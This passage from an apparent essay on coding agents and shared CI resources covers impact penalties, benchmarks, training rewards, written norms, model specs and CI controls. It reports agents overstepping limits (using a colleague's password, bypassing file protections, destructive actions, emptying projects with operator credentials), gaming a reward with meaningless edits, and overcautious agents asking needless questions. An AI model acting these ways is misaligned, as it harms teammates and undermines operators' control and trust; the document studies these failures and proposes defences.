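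*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds the rewards that other people are likely to receive to the agent's own reward, weighting each person's reward by a "caring coefficient" that sets how much that person counts. In its example of a shared resource, a worker carries a tool all day after finishing with it, so nobody else can use it. An agent that holds a build runner after its job is done similarly keeps it from teammates.

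Suppose an agent uses this approach, and each colleague loses one point for every minute she waits and has a caring coefficient of 1. If ten shared runners are busy half the time, the agent loses about half a point for running a needless ten-minute job. If they are busy 95% of the time, it loses 377 points. The penalty in relative reachability doesn't rise with load in this way. But someone has to tell the agent what its colleagues value, and the method assumes that they don't change their behaviour in response to the agent. The experiments used simple grid worlds with tools and building materials.

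An agent rewarded for its colleagues' welfare may also help them without being asked. It might cancel one colleague's run so another finishes sooner, or tidy a branch that isn't its operator's or part of its task. Alizadeh Alamdari et al. offer a version that penalises harm but gives no credit for improvements, which suits a coding agent better, though the agent would still have to do the permission check first.

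None of these methods settles how heavy the penalty should be. Turner and colleagues found that their agent never reached its goal when the penalty was above a certain strength. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the gap may be narrow between a penalty so strong that the AI does nothing and one too weak to restrain it. They also warn that many AIs with little individual impact could have a large impact together, a familiar problem when twenty agents share one queue. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) calls a formal definition of low impact elusive. For a shared pipeline, an estimate of waiting time is easier to calculate and correct.

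### What benchmarks measure

Most tests of coding agents measure whether the agent finished the task. Newer benchmarks also check what else it did. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes about 7,500 runs of 500 harmless tasks with opportunities to overstep, such as a request to tidy a folder that contains the only copy of some passwords. Agents in three products that let them act freely overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. In OpenHands, which asks before continuing, the range was 0.2% to 4.5%.

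The software around the model made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. On matched tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs when Qu and colleagues removed that statement. A test that states the limits clearly can therefore make an agent look better at inferring them than it is.

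*SNARE* (2026) found that agents overstepped in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, but it searched for situations that cause overstepping. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tried to make the situations more natural. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another AI continue as the user. In one scenario, GitHub rejected the agent's password while a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. The three models they tested used the colleague's password in 1% to 6% of sessions.

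About seven in ten of Lim and Neo's sessions received the lowest possible score for overstepping. The most worrying result came after they added a written rule against bypassing file protections. Two models stopped bypassing them entirely, but Kimi K3 sometimes continued, so a written rule can greatly reduce this behaviour without reliably preventing it.

Success on office tasks also doesn't guarantee restraint. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and 15.2% of runs caused an unauthorised side effect. Among models with similar success rates, the rate of these side effects differed by up to a factor of 4.7. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4% on the rest.

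Newer models appear less likely to take destructive actions or work around barriers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra took no destructive actions in a set of deliberately tricky workplace tests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 2.9% of them. When Astra ran into a barrier such as a denied permission, it looked for a way around it in 19% of tests, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI also found that, in rare cases, Astra used privileged access without clear approval in simulated engineering work.

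These benchmarks concentrate on permission and lasting changes. Qu and colleagues count an action as overeager only if the user hadn't authorised it and it changed something or read sensitive data. Starting forty permitted pipeline runs wouldn't count. A benchmark that measured the delays those runs cause would need to simulate colleagues who share a pool of runners with the agent, and report how long the colleagues waited alongside how many tasks the agent completed.

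### Training agents to disturb less

Some developers already train models to avoid one kind of lasting damage. *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. OpenAI trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits in place. Ordinary coding tasks don't include another person in the training environment. A simulated colleague waiting for a runner could similarly help train models to avoid causing congestion.

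Other researchers reward models for making smaller changes, which should leave less for reviewers to read and fewer lines that could conflict. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put small bugs into 400 working programs, so they knew the smallest fix for each. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 often rewrote more than they needed to. Reinforcement learning taught smaller edits better than training on examples did, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of bugs.

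A training reward can penalize stray changes more than mistakes in the requested change. *AiXapply* (2026) trains a model to insert a given change into a file. The reward starts at 1 and drops by 0.25 for each error in the change and by 0.35 for each side effect elsewhere. These weights seem sensible because a reviewer is already looking at the requested change and may miss an edit somewhere else.

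To allow for tasks that need large changes, *CROCODIL* (2026) compares the size of the model's edit with the size of the human developer's and lowers the reward as the ratio rises. A 500-line change isn't a fault if a person also needed 500 lines. A similar comparison could work for pipeline runs, using the number developers usually need for similar PRs as the reference.

### How a cost rule could go wrong

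An agent penalized for running tests might run too few of them. Suppose a successful task earns 1 point and each test run deducts 0.2. The agent will skip a run that would raise its chance of success by ten percentage points, even if the runners are idle. If the penalty is 0.05, it will do that run. The penalty has to match the actual burden on other people, which is close to zero when machines are idle.

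*QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) penalises large edits only in correct repairs, and only once the model succeeds often enough on that problem. This prevents the model from improving its score with a tiny change that doesn't work. A developer could penalise pipeline runs under the same conditions. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the cost per successful task, which also counts against an agent that saves money by failing.

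Fixed limits are cruder than weighing each run. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) warns that a badly chosen cap can stop an agent before it reaches a solution, and that people may then blame the model. Skipping a final check can also lose the team more time than it saves. If a change has a 30% chance of breaking the main branch, and a break would delay ten colleagues by 20 minutes each, the expected loss is 60 minutes of their time. A 40-minute check is therefore worth running unless each minute it occupies the runner delays other people by more than a minute and a half in total.

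A cautious agent can also ask too many questions. If each one takes two minutes to answer, an agent that asks before forty ordinary pushes uses 80 minutes of its operator's day. For recoverable actions, it should ask only if the expected damage outweighs the interruption and the answer could change what it does. The expected loss in the earlier force-push example was only 36 seconds, so the agent wouldn't need to ask. When it has several questions, it can put them in one message.

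Asking for confirmation also seems to help less as models improve. In OpenAI's workplace tests, telling models when to ask for approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Some smaller models don't ask when they should. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained versions learned to ask when a request could refer to more than one contact. *AgentBoundary* (2026) scores completed tasks, forbidden side effects and unnecessary refusals separately, so excessive caution is visible even in an agent with a good safety record.

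Any measure can also become a target that a model meets without doing better work. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a bonus for suggestions that contained several separate edits. The median number of edits rose from 1.33 to 1.41, partly because models added meaningless edits such as trivial comments, and the quality of the suggestions fell. The paper recommends removing the bonus.

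A penalty for each push could fail in much the same way. The agent could save up a day of unrelated changes and push them together, which would reduce the load on the runners but leave a reviewer with an unreadable PR. If the penalty were for runner-minutes, the agent could delete slow tests. A developer can make these workarounds harder by also penalizing review time and later repairs, and by checking the results against records not used in the reward, such as how long other people's jobs waited.

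## Written norms for a small footprint

Anyone who runs a coding agent can give it written instructions, whereas only a company that trains a model can change its training reward. For shared repositories, the most general instruction is a minimal-footprint norm: among actions that achieve the requested result equally well, the agent should choose the one that uses the least shared capacity, leaves the fewest unrequested changes and takes the least of other people's attention.

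The norm settles the choice when one action is better in some of these respects and worse in none. If an agent can deliver the same calendar fix with one pipeline run or with six, it should use one, and it doesn't need to estimate how much burden a run adds. If the five extra runs would spare a reviewer an hour of checking, the norm alone doesn't settle the choice, and the agent has to weigh the extra runs against the reviewer's time.

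An agent that follows the small-footprint norm may do more work than one that ignores it, for example by running the tests forty times in its own container to avoid one failed run on the shared pipeline. Skipping the tests would use less machine time, but the fix would be less likely to work, so the agent wouldn't have achieved the result equally well.

Following instructions isn't enough to keep an agent's footprint small, because most instructions leave open choices such as how often to push. An agent told to fix a bug follows that instruction whether it pushes once or forty times. If the operator asks for a run after every edit, the norm gives the agent a reason to mention the burden on the build system and teammates, but not to refuse.

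The related security principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access it needs. This limits what an agent can do, but its footprint depends on how it uses the access it has. For example, an agent with permission to push to only one branch can still use that permission to fill every job slot the team has.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to keep each action proportionate to the task and to prefer approaches that are "minimally disruptive — to the user, as well as non-users". It also ranked reversible actions by who would have to reverse them, preferring those the model could undo itself. Before an irreversible step, a model should consider making a backup or doing a dry run, and afterwards it should record what it did and how to undo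 it.

That covers a teammate whose branch an agent is about to overwrite, but less clearly one who is waiting for a runner. OpenAI's examples of side effects included spending money, deleting files, handing work to another agent and generating tokens, since tokens take the user's time and money. None involved delaying other people on shared machines, although the reference to non-users could apply to such delays.

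On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision that reorganised the rules around five values. One is care, which includes attending to the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). These norms presumably include a team's customs for pushing and reviewing code, so the revision gives an OpenAI model a more direct reason to respect those customs.

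The same revision also weakened the protection against side effects. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a changelog entry recording that the section on side effects is now a "user-level principle", which users can override with an explicit instruction. It was previously at the root level, which they can't override. Letting users override it makes sense for most side effects, because a user who says "delete the old emails without asking" is risking her own emails. But an operator who tells an agent to ignore the queue for runners is waiving a protection that belongs to her colleagues.

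The change may matter little in practice. Under the 2025 version, users could already agree with the model on which side effects were acceptable, and Mowshowitz mentions that Anthropic's Claude Opus model judged the change to make no functional difference. Under the new version, models also shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action, so an agent limited to three pipeline runs shouldn't start a second agent to get three more.

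Anthropic relies less on rules of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. An agent with a general disposition to consider colleagues might take account of a crowded queue even if nobody had listed it as a side effect. But a team would find that disposition much harder to check than whether an agent made a backup, which it can confirm from a log.

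Both companies describe these documents as aims. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, notes that OpenAI attaches a similar warning to the new Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour. The same post adds that a model should balance its concern for side effects against finishing the task quickly and effectively.

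### From product defaults to repository files

Companies that sell coding agents turn these general aims into settings and default instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, a user has turned on automatic code changes and asks for a fix to a memory leak. The setting counts as permission to edit the file, so the assistant makes the change and reports which function it corrected. It would be hard to argue that the setting also permits the assistant to push the fix and start the shared tests.

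Products limit agents' pushes in different ways. GitHub's Copilot agent works on one branch per session, which keeps its mistakes away from other people's branches. The terminal agent described earlier has to ask before any push, which saves machine time but takes up its operator's attention. No default can suit every team, because the company that sets it doesn't know whether a push to a particular repository starts one job or eighty.

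A team can fill that gap with an instruction file, a text file in the repository that tells coding agents how to build and test the project and which conventions to follow. This file is often called AGENTS.md, and Claude Code uses a similar one called CLAUDE.md. It can include facts that an agent couldn't work out from the code, for example that the Mac runners are always busy on Thursdays before a release.

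Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, text that a model reads through a tool has no authority by default, because anyone could have written it. An AGENTS.md file gains authority when a product loads it as instructions or an operator tells the agent to follow it. Even then, the agent shouldn't follow every line. In OpenAI's example, someone has tampered with a company wiki so that it tells the assistant to switch off two-factor authentication, and OpenAI wants the assistant to question the instruction first. An agent should be just as suspicious of an instruction file that tells it to disable a repository's protections.

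### Open-source projects' rules on AI

Volunteer projects have to deal with agents whose operators they have never met, and some have written rules for these agents. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required a person's involvement, and 51%, or about 60, required contributors to disclose their use of AI. An agent that treated the lack of a written policy as permission would go ahead in nearly nine out of ten of the 1,000 projects.

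Robles and German examined why projects adopt such policies. The reasons included scarce maintainer attention, legal risk, and the wish to keep a way for newcomers to learn. Machine time was not among the main ones, perhaps because GitHub gives public projects free runners. A contributor could follow such a policy fully, disclosing the AI and answering every question, and still fill the project's job slots for an afternoon.

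Strict rules also affect people who did nothing wrong. An older study by Pinto and colleagues found that casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7% of the commits. A form that takes every contributor twenty minutes would therefore largely burden people who plan to submit one small fix. Afroz and colleagues estimated that, as AI-generated contributions put more pressure on projects, the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than otherwise expected. That estimate doesn't separate the effect of stricter rules from that of worse contributions.

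### Seven norms for an instruction file

A team could turn the minimal-footprint norm into a short list for its agents:

1. Test on your own machine before you push.
2. Push when a piece of work is finished, not after every edit.
3. Rerun a check only for a reason that someone else could verify, and state it.
4. Work on your own branch.
5. Change only what the task needs, and report other problems you find.
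6. Delete the temporary branches you created.
7. When you finish, state what you used and what you left behind.

Testing locally comes first because a failure on the agent's own machine delays nobody. But some "local" tests connect to a database that the whole team shares. If a test starts by emptying that database, a colleague giving a demonstration could lose her data, even though the agent has used no CI time. The agent should check where the tests connect before it runs them. If the shared pipeline creates a fresh database for every run, testing there is less disruptive.

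Pushing only finished work prevents runs whose results nobody needs. Sometimes, though, a colleague can't begin her part until she knows the name of a function the agent is writing and the data it expects. If an early push would let her start two hours sooner, the agent should push the unfinished version and label it as a draft, because a ten-minute run on ten runners that are busy 80% of the time delays other people by about 17 minutes in total.

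Agents must give a verifiable reason for a rerun because a language model can always produce a plausible one. "The log shows a network timeout, and this test passed on the main branch an hour ago" is a much better justification than "the test seems flaky." Even justified reruns can overload the queue. If a server that supplies code libraries goes down and twenty agents' runs fail, all twenty have a good reason to retry, but retrying at once may fill the queue with jobs that fail again. An operator with many agents should have one of them rerun a single job while the others wait for the result.

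An agent that works on its own branch can make mistakes without blocking anyone else. But when a colleague asks an agent to finish her half-complete PR, it should add commits to her branch, as she has asked, and leave her existing commits unchanged. If it instead opens a second PR from a new branch, the reviewer has to compare two versions of the same change.

Staying within the task keeps the change small enough to review and makes conflicts less likely. This is hardest when the agent finds a problem that affects everyone, such as a broken test on the main branch. OpenAI's 2025 Spec required the model to notify the user and seek approval for any out-of-scope action, even one that seemed to be in the user's interest. This is useful even for a two-line repair, because if five agents each repair the same broken test, the team gets five PRs for one problem. An agent that finds no existing report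 should file one naming the failing test and offer to fix it separately.

Temporary branches clutter the list that teammates search, and the agent that created them can best identify them. Before deleting one, the agent should check who wrote the latest commits, because a colleague may have added one that isn't the agent's to delete. The agent may also run out of time before it can clean up, since OpenAI's 2025 Spec required every agreed scope to include a time limit after which the model stops. If the agent lists its temporary branches in the PR when it creates them, someone else can finish the cleanup.

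The final report is useful because most of an agent's footprint is invisible to the people it affects. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues report that 61.1% of the reviewers they surveyed wanted more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause for 29.3% of them when AI wrote the code, compared with 14.6% when a person did. The paper recommends that tools distinguish what an AI claims from what a person has confirmed. A good report might read: "I ran the pipeline three times, including one rerun after a network timeout. I deleted the temporary branch. Nobody has tried this on a Mac." An operator with twenty agents won't want twenty reports, so the agents should give her one combined summary and tell each reviewer only what affects that reviewer's PR.

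### When the norms conflict

If a reviewer asks for small commits but the team pays for every pipeline run, the agent can divide its work into, say, five commits and push them together. This uses only one run, because each push starts a single run regardless of how many commits it contains.

If the reviewer wants five separate PRs, that conflicts with keeping a small footprint, because each PR needs its own run. With a single ten-minute Linux job per run, the four extra runs cost 24 cents, which is negligible if they save the reviewer even five minutes. The delay to other people depends on how busy the runners are. By the earlier estimates for ten shared runners, the four extra jobs delay others by a total of two minutes when the runners are 50% busy, about 68 minutes at 80% and about 25 hours at 95%. The agent should open five PRs at 50% and offer five commits in one PR at 95%. At 80%, the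 choice depends on how much reviewing time the split would save, and the reviewer is the best person to ask.

Staying within the task can also conflict with using less machine time. An agent fixing a typo in the documentation may notice that the repository runs its full tests even for documentation-only changes. If the team makes twenty such changes a week and each run takes ten minutes, skipping the tests would save 200 minutes a week. But the setting affects every teammate, and someone may have a reason for it, such as tests that run the code samples in the documentation. The agent should propose the change and leave the decision to whoever maintains the pipeline.

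An operator's wishes can conflict with a project's rules. For example, she may want the agent to push after every edit so that she can follow the work from her phone, when the project's rule is to push only finished changes. The project's rule should prevail because she uses the project's machines with its permission. She can still follow the work through the agent's log or on a branch where the tests don't run.

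### Whether agents follow written rules

The overstepping experiments by Qu and colleagues and by Lim and Neo suggest that explicit limits help a great deal, though they don't stop every model. But those experiments involved clear prohibitions, and "don't use this password" is probably easier to follow than "push when a piece of work is finished", which requires an agent to decide what counts as finished and to remember the rule after an hour of editing. Neither experiment measured pushes or reruns, so the results don't show how well agents would follow most of the seven norms.

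OpenAI has released test scenarios for its whole Model Spec and reports broad improvement over successive models. It acknowledges that part of the improvement comes from testing older models against rules written after their release. OpenAI says models still break the rules because training may lag behind the latest text, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can't cover every situation.

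Rules for contributors may have some effect too. Chen and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that projects with explicit AI policies disclosed AI use more and had richer review discussions. The policy isn't necessarily the cause, because projects that write one may also have maintainers who pay closer attention to reviews.

A team can test its own file by giving agents similar tasks with and without it, then comparing the number of pipeline runs and the share of tasks completed. The share completed matters because an agent could also reduce its runs by testing too little. If the average falls from three runs to two, but individual tasks typically vary by about two runs in either direction, twenty tasks in each group are too few to rule out chance. A hundred in each would be enough.

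### Long rule files and constant questions

Some developers object that agents ignore long instruction files. Even a very reliable agent is more likely to break a rule when it has more of them. If it follows each rule in 98% of sessions and its lapses are independent, it follows all seven norms in 87% of sessions, but would follow all of thirty rules in only 55%. The team should therefore keep the few rules that prevent the most trouble and leave out advice the agent would follow anyway.

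Long files also cost money, because the agent's software usually resends the instructions to the model at every step. A 5,000-token file in a task with 60 steps adds 300,000 tokens. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, this costs 60 cents, about as much as a ten-minute run on a Mac. A 200-token file would cost just over two cents. Many AI companies charge less for repeated text, so the real difference may be smaller, but a long file still has to prevent some wasted runs to pay for itself.

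Even a capable agent can need a rule file, because it can't work out by reasoning alone that the team shares its Mac minutes with another department. OpenAI defends specific rules in its own Spec by arguing that a model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation, so a rule can save it from having to guess. OpenAI also notes that some rules only make up for weaker models. It once had to advise models to show their working on calculations, but newer ones do so without the advice. Teams should likewise remove rules that their agents no longer need.

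Permission requests take time, and they can stop working as a safeguard. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec that a model may train its user to approve everything automatically if it asks about trivial actions. An operator who has approved forty ordinary pushes in one morning may well approve a force push without reading the request.

OpenAI recommends agreeing on the limits once, at the start. In its example of a business trip to London, the assistant confirms the hotel's location, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline in a single message before it books anything. OpenAI also suggests recording such limits in fixed fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that software can check them. A coding agent could propose one branch, up to three pipeline runs and no changes to the CI settings. It would have to ask the operator for a fourth run, but by then it could show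 why the first three weren't enough.

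## Technical limits, quotas and prices

A limit of three pipeline runs is more reliable if the CI system enforces it, because the agent then can't exceed it by forgetting it or making an exception. Teams can build many such limits into the systems they share. Most of these limits have a drawback, usually a slower result or a small chance of missing a bug.

### Cancelling and skipping runs

When an agent pushes a new version while tests on the old one are still running, CI can cancel the old run. On GitHub, a workflow can be configured to put its runs in a group and cancel any run in progress when a new one joins. Suppose an agent pushes six times, five minutes apart, and each push starts one 20-minute job. Without cancellation, the six runs use 120 minutes. With cancellation, the first five runs stop after five minutes each and the last one finishes, for a total of 45 minutes.

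If each new push cancels the previous run, an agent that keeps pushing never gets a complete result, so a test that fails in minute 15 stays hidden until the pushes stop. If the concurrency group's name includes the workflow but not the branch, an agent's push will also cancel colleagues' runs on other branches. Teams should exempt releases from cancellation, since stopping one midway can leave a website half updated.

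A path filter starts a workflow only when a change touches certain files, so a correction to the documentation doesn't start the Mac tests. Filters use almost no machine time, but if one skips a whole workflow that contains a required check, GitHub leaves the check pending and the PR can't merge. A team can avoid this by starting the workflow anyway and skipping the expensive job inside it, because GitHub counts a skipped job as a success.

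Galbraith recommends running checks where the agent writes the code, before it commits anything. This keeps most failures off the shared runners, but the operator has to supply a sandbox that resembles them, with the same libraries and perhaps a database. Moving the checks helps the team only if the sandbox doesn't use the team's own minutes. The sandbox for GitHub's Copilot agent does use them.

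### Matching tests to changes

Most changes can affect only a small part of a program, so a team can save a lot of machine time by running only the tests that might fail. Identifying those tests is difficult.

One method uses records of earlier runs. Datadog sells a test selection service that determines which code each test covers. When someone changes a file, the service runs only the tests that cover it. In the calendar program, the leap-year and reminder tests use the date file but the login test doesn't, so an agent that edits the date file would run only the first two.

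Another method is to read the code and see which files refer to which. Forge, a software project whose tests had reached 62,000 lines, works roughly as follows:

1. Compare the branch with the point where it split from the main code, and list the changed files.
2. Find the package, or section of the program, that each file belongs to.
3. If the references between files are reliable, run only the tests connected to the changed ones.
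4. If they aren't, run all the tests for that package. This happens, for example, when someone has deleted a file or when the program works out which file to load only while it is running.
5. If the change affects something that many packages share, such as the list of library versions or the structure of the database, include more packages.

Steps 4 and 5 are cautious because skipping a necessary test can let a bug into the main branch, while running an unnecessary one wastes a few seconds. This caution limits the savings in a project where nearly every file depends on a few shared ones, because most of its tests will still run most of the time.

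Test selection takes computing time, and it has to finish before the tests can start. Anthropic's service fell behind for this reason. With 25 times as many jobs, a service that was busy 4% of the time becomes fully busy, and requests pile up. Jobs must then either wait for the selection or, as Anthropic's often did, run tests that might be unnecessary. Running the extra tests is safe for the code but gives the runners more work when they are busiest. A team that adopts test selection should therefore track how long the selection takes, as well as how many tests it skips.

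### Testing changes in batches

A merge queue can save runs by testing several approved changes together. Suppose it tests *n* changes in one run and, if that run fails, tests each of them again alone. If each change has an independent chance *p* of failing, the whole batch passes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The queue always needs one run for the batch, and with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ it needs *n* more. Dividing the average by *n* gives

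runs per change = 1/*n* + 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 5%, batches of five need 0.43 runs per change, less than half as many as separate testing. At 20%, they need 0.87, and above about 27% they need more runs than separate testing. The table shows the runs per change for other batch sizes.

| Failure rate | Batches of 3 | Batches of 5 | Batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
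| 5% | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Shah and colleagues found that 23% to 28% of runs by Devin and Cursor failed. The failure rate in a queue should be lower, because a change normally has to pass its own tests before it joins. But a team that lets agents queue changes they haven't tested properly loses most of the benefit of batching.

Batching delays a working change when another change in the batch fails, because the working change then has to wait for a second run. In a batch of five, the chance of this is 19% if 5% of changes fail and 59% if 20% fail. Retesting each change alone can also miss two changes that work separately but break the program together. When a batch fails but every change in it passes alone, the queue should test them in combination before merging them.

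Flaky tests do less harm here than the formula suggests. If a flaky test fails 18% of runs regardless of the code, it fails a batch of five no more often than a single change. The queue then needs about 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38 runs per change, plus any reruns, compared with at least one without batching.

### Limiting what an agent can damage

Protecting a branch is the simplest defence against the worst accidents. On GitHub, an administrator can forbid anyone to force-push to the main branch or delete it, and can require every change to arrive through a PR that has passed its checks. If an agent then tries a forbidden command by mistake, it gets an error message and the branch doesn't change. The protection slows down emergency repairs, which tempts people to relax it when they most need it, as happened on Zabriskie. It also does little good if the agent has an administrator's credentials and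 can switch it off.

Protecting main does not stop an agent from pushing to colleagues' working branches. GitHub's access tokens, the passwords that programs use, can limit an agent to particular repositories and kinds of action, but not to particular branches. A team can add that limit with a rule that lets the agent's account push only to branches whose names begin with, say, "agent/". A colleague who wants an agent to finish her own PR then has to ask for an exception.

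Karakun's agent emptied two projects with its operator's credentials, then restored them with the same credentials. A narrower token would have prevented both the damage and the repair. That restriction still seems worthwhile because a person can restore a project from its history, but the team needs someone available to do it.

A push made with GitHub's temporary workflow token generally doesn't start further workflows. This built-in limit stops an agent and a pipeline from triggering each other in a loop, but it also means that the agent's changes may go untested. Teams often give the agent a different credential so that the tests run, and then they need another way to stop the loop.

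A team can also require a person's approval before an agent's change starts CI. GitHub made this the default when it launched its coding agent in 2025. Approval makes sense when a stranger's agent submits a change to a public project, since the tests run code that nobody on the project has read. For a team's own agents, it is usually too expensive. If checking and approving a run takes one minute of a developer's time, worth a dollar, it costs far more than the six cents of machine time it might save. It can also cause long delays. An agent that finishes at six in the evening might not get its test results until nine the next morning, even if the only error is a missing comma.

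### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub includes several of these limits in Agentic Workflows, a tool for running coding agents inside GitHub Actions. GitHub made the tool generally available on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). A maintainer describes a task, such as sorting new bug reports, in plain English, and the tool converts the description into an ordinary workflow.

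In GitHub's own example, an agent looks for risky changes in a project's list of libraries and comments on an issue. The work takes four jobs:

1. The first job checks that whoever started the workflow is allowed to, and cleans up the input.
2. The agent reads the repository and drafts a comment. Its token can read the code but can't change anything.
3. A job with no permissions at all examines the draft for malicious content.
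4. The last job posts the comment, with a token that can write to issues.

The agent therefore never holds a credential that can damage the code. A separate layer checks its proposals against a fixed set of permitted actions. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), this layer can also filter by number of calls, which should help against an agent that tries to post fifty comments. Teams can also require a person's approval before any job that writes. As InfoQ pointed out, a team loses these protections wherever it gives the agent direct write access.

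The four jobs keep the agent away from the write token, but they use more machine time than one job would. On a private repository, GitHub rounds each job up to a whole minute, so even a trivial task is billed for at least four minutes, or 2.4 cents on Linux, which is a very low price for that separation.

Rojas reports that GitHub charges for the tool's AI use in credits worth one cent each and stops a run at 1,000 credits, or $10, unless the team changes the limit. This limits how much an agent stuck in a loop can spend, but not how many runs start. If a workflow responds to every new issue and 100 arrive in a day, it can spend $1,000 without any run exceeding its cap. The cap also doesn't cover the time people take to read the results.

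### How many teams set limits

*GHAgentCI*, the dataset of agent workflows, gives a rough picture of how carefully teams use such controls. Its latest snapshot has 9,265 workflows from public projects. About 38% appear to review code and 34% to sort issues, while only 6% implement changes. Most of these agents therefore don't need to write to the code.

*GHAgentCI* found that 85% of workflows that start when someone files an issue or writes a comment restrict who can start them, but only 19% declare what the agent's token may do. The other 81% get the repository's default permissions, which are read-only for most repositories created since early 2023. A missing declaration therefore doesn't necessarily mean broad permissions, and a declaration can itself grant write access. But most of these workflows depend on a setting outside the workflow file, which a reviewer of the file won't see and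 an administrator can change for unrelated reasons.

In 327 workflows, a PR from outside the project can start a job that may have access to the project's secrets. Only 55% of these workflows restrict who can trigger them. In the other 150 or so, a stranger may be able to start an agent at the project's expense.

Teams also seldom fix the version of the actions, or ready-made components, that launch their agents. Only 24% of the actions in the issue and comment group point to an exact commit, so an update by an action's author could change how an agent behaves without the team's approval. GitHub (2026) now offers lockfiles, which record the exact commit of each action, and lets administrators require them.

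The data come from workflow files, so they don't show what any agent did. An estimated 44% of repositories remove their agent workflows within a year of adopting them. The dataset doesn't include the reasons, and some teams may only have moved the agent to a file that the researchers couldn't detect.

### Dividing up scarce machines

Cancellation and test selection reduce the number of jobs, but a team may still have more than its runners can handle, and then it has to decide whose jobs wait.

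Quotas are easy to understand but often cover the wrong period. Meiklejohn's agents used about 90% of a $200 CI quota in one night. If the quota was meant to last a month, a daily limit of $6.67 would have stopped them after roughly seven of their 195 hours of runner time. A daily limit would also stop a team in the middle of a busy release, so someone needs the authority to raise it. A quota shared by the whole team lets one operator's agents use up everyone's allowance, so each operator should have a separate quota.

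Giving people's jobs priority protects colleagues more directly. Suppose one runner is busy 80% of the time, 30% with people's jobs and 50% with agents', and job lengths average ten minutes and vary as in the earlier queueing example. In a single line, jobs wait an average of 40 minutes. If people's jobs instead go ahead of any agents' jobs that haven't started, a person's job waits for whatever is already running, which takes 8 minutes on average (counting times when the runner is idle), and for the people's jobs ahead of it. Its average wait *W* is therefore 8 + 0.3*W*, or about 11 minutes. Agents' jobs wait an average of about 57 minutes.

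Giving people's jobs priority over agents' jobs leaves the total amount of waiting unchanged but moves it to jobs that can usually wait, since an agent doesn't lose its train of thought. The rule causes a harmful delay when a person urgently needs an agent's fix, and operators can evade it by having their agents push under the operators' names.

A cruder version is to give agents separate runners. Agents then can't delay anyone else, but one pool can sit idle while the other has a queue. If a team splits ten runners that are busy 80% of the time into two equally busy groups of five, the average wait rises from 2 minutes to 5.5.

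Tuman (2026), in *GitHub's Recent Crisis Has a Simple Fix*, wants GitHub to delay organisations that send too much at once. For example, after five PRs in a minute, the sixth would wait ten minutes. Tuman argues that agents would get around a simple hourly limit by running more copies in parallel, and hopes that a forced pause would make people read what their agents had written. But a limit on the organisation's total would also stop the parallel copies, without any delay. Tuman's version would also hold up a colleague who opened the sixth PR herself, which is the kind of burden the limit should prevent. And an operator could just as easily spend the pause doing something other than reading.

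Delaying CI briefly after an agent pushes makes sense, because CI can skip the first version if the agent pushes again within two minutes.

Economists would probably prefer a price, because an operator with an urgent job could pay it while others held back. But the price would have to rise when the machines are busy for operators to take account of the queue. If each minute of delay costs a dollar, the earlier estimates for ten shared runners put the right charge for the delay a ten-minute job causes at 50 cents when the runners are 50% busy and $17 when they are 80% busy. GitHub charges six cents for the machine in both cases. People would find it tiresome to check a changing price before every push, but an agent could do so easily and wait until evening if its task wasn't urgent.

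### What GitHub charges, and sending the bill to the right person

GitHub charges $0.006 a minute for Linux jobs and $0.062 for Mac jobs, but only in private repositories. Jobs on a team's own machines are still free. If GitHub revives its postponed fee of $0.002 a minute for those jobs, a company whose agents use 500,000 minutes a month on its own machines would pay an extra $1,000 a month.

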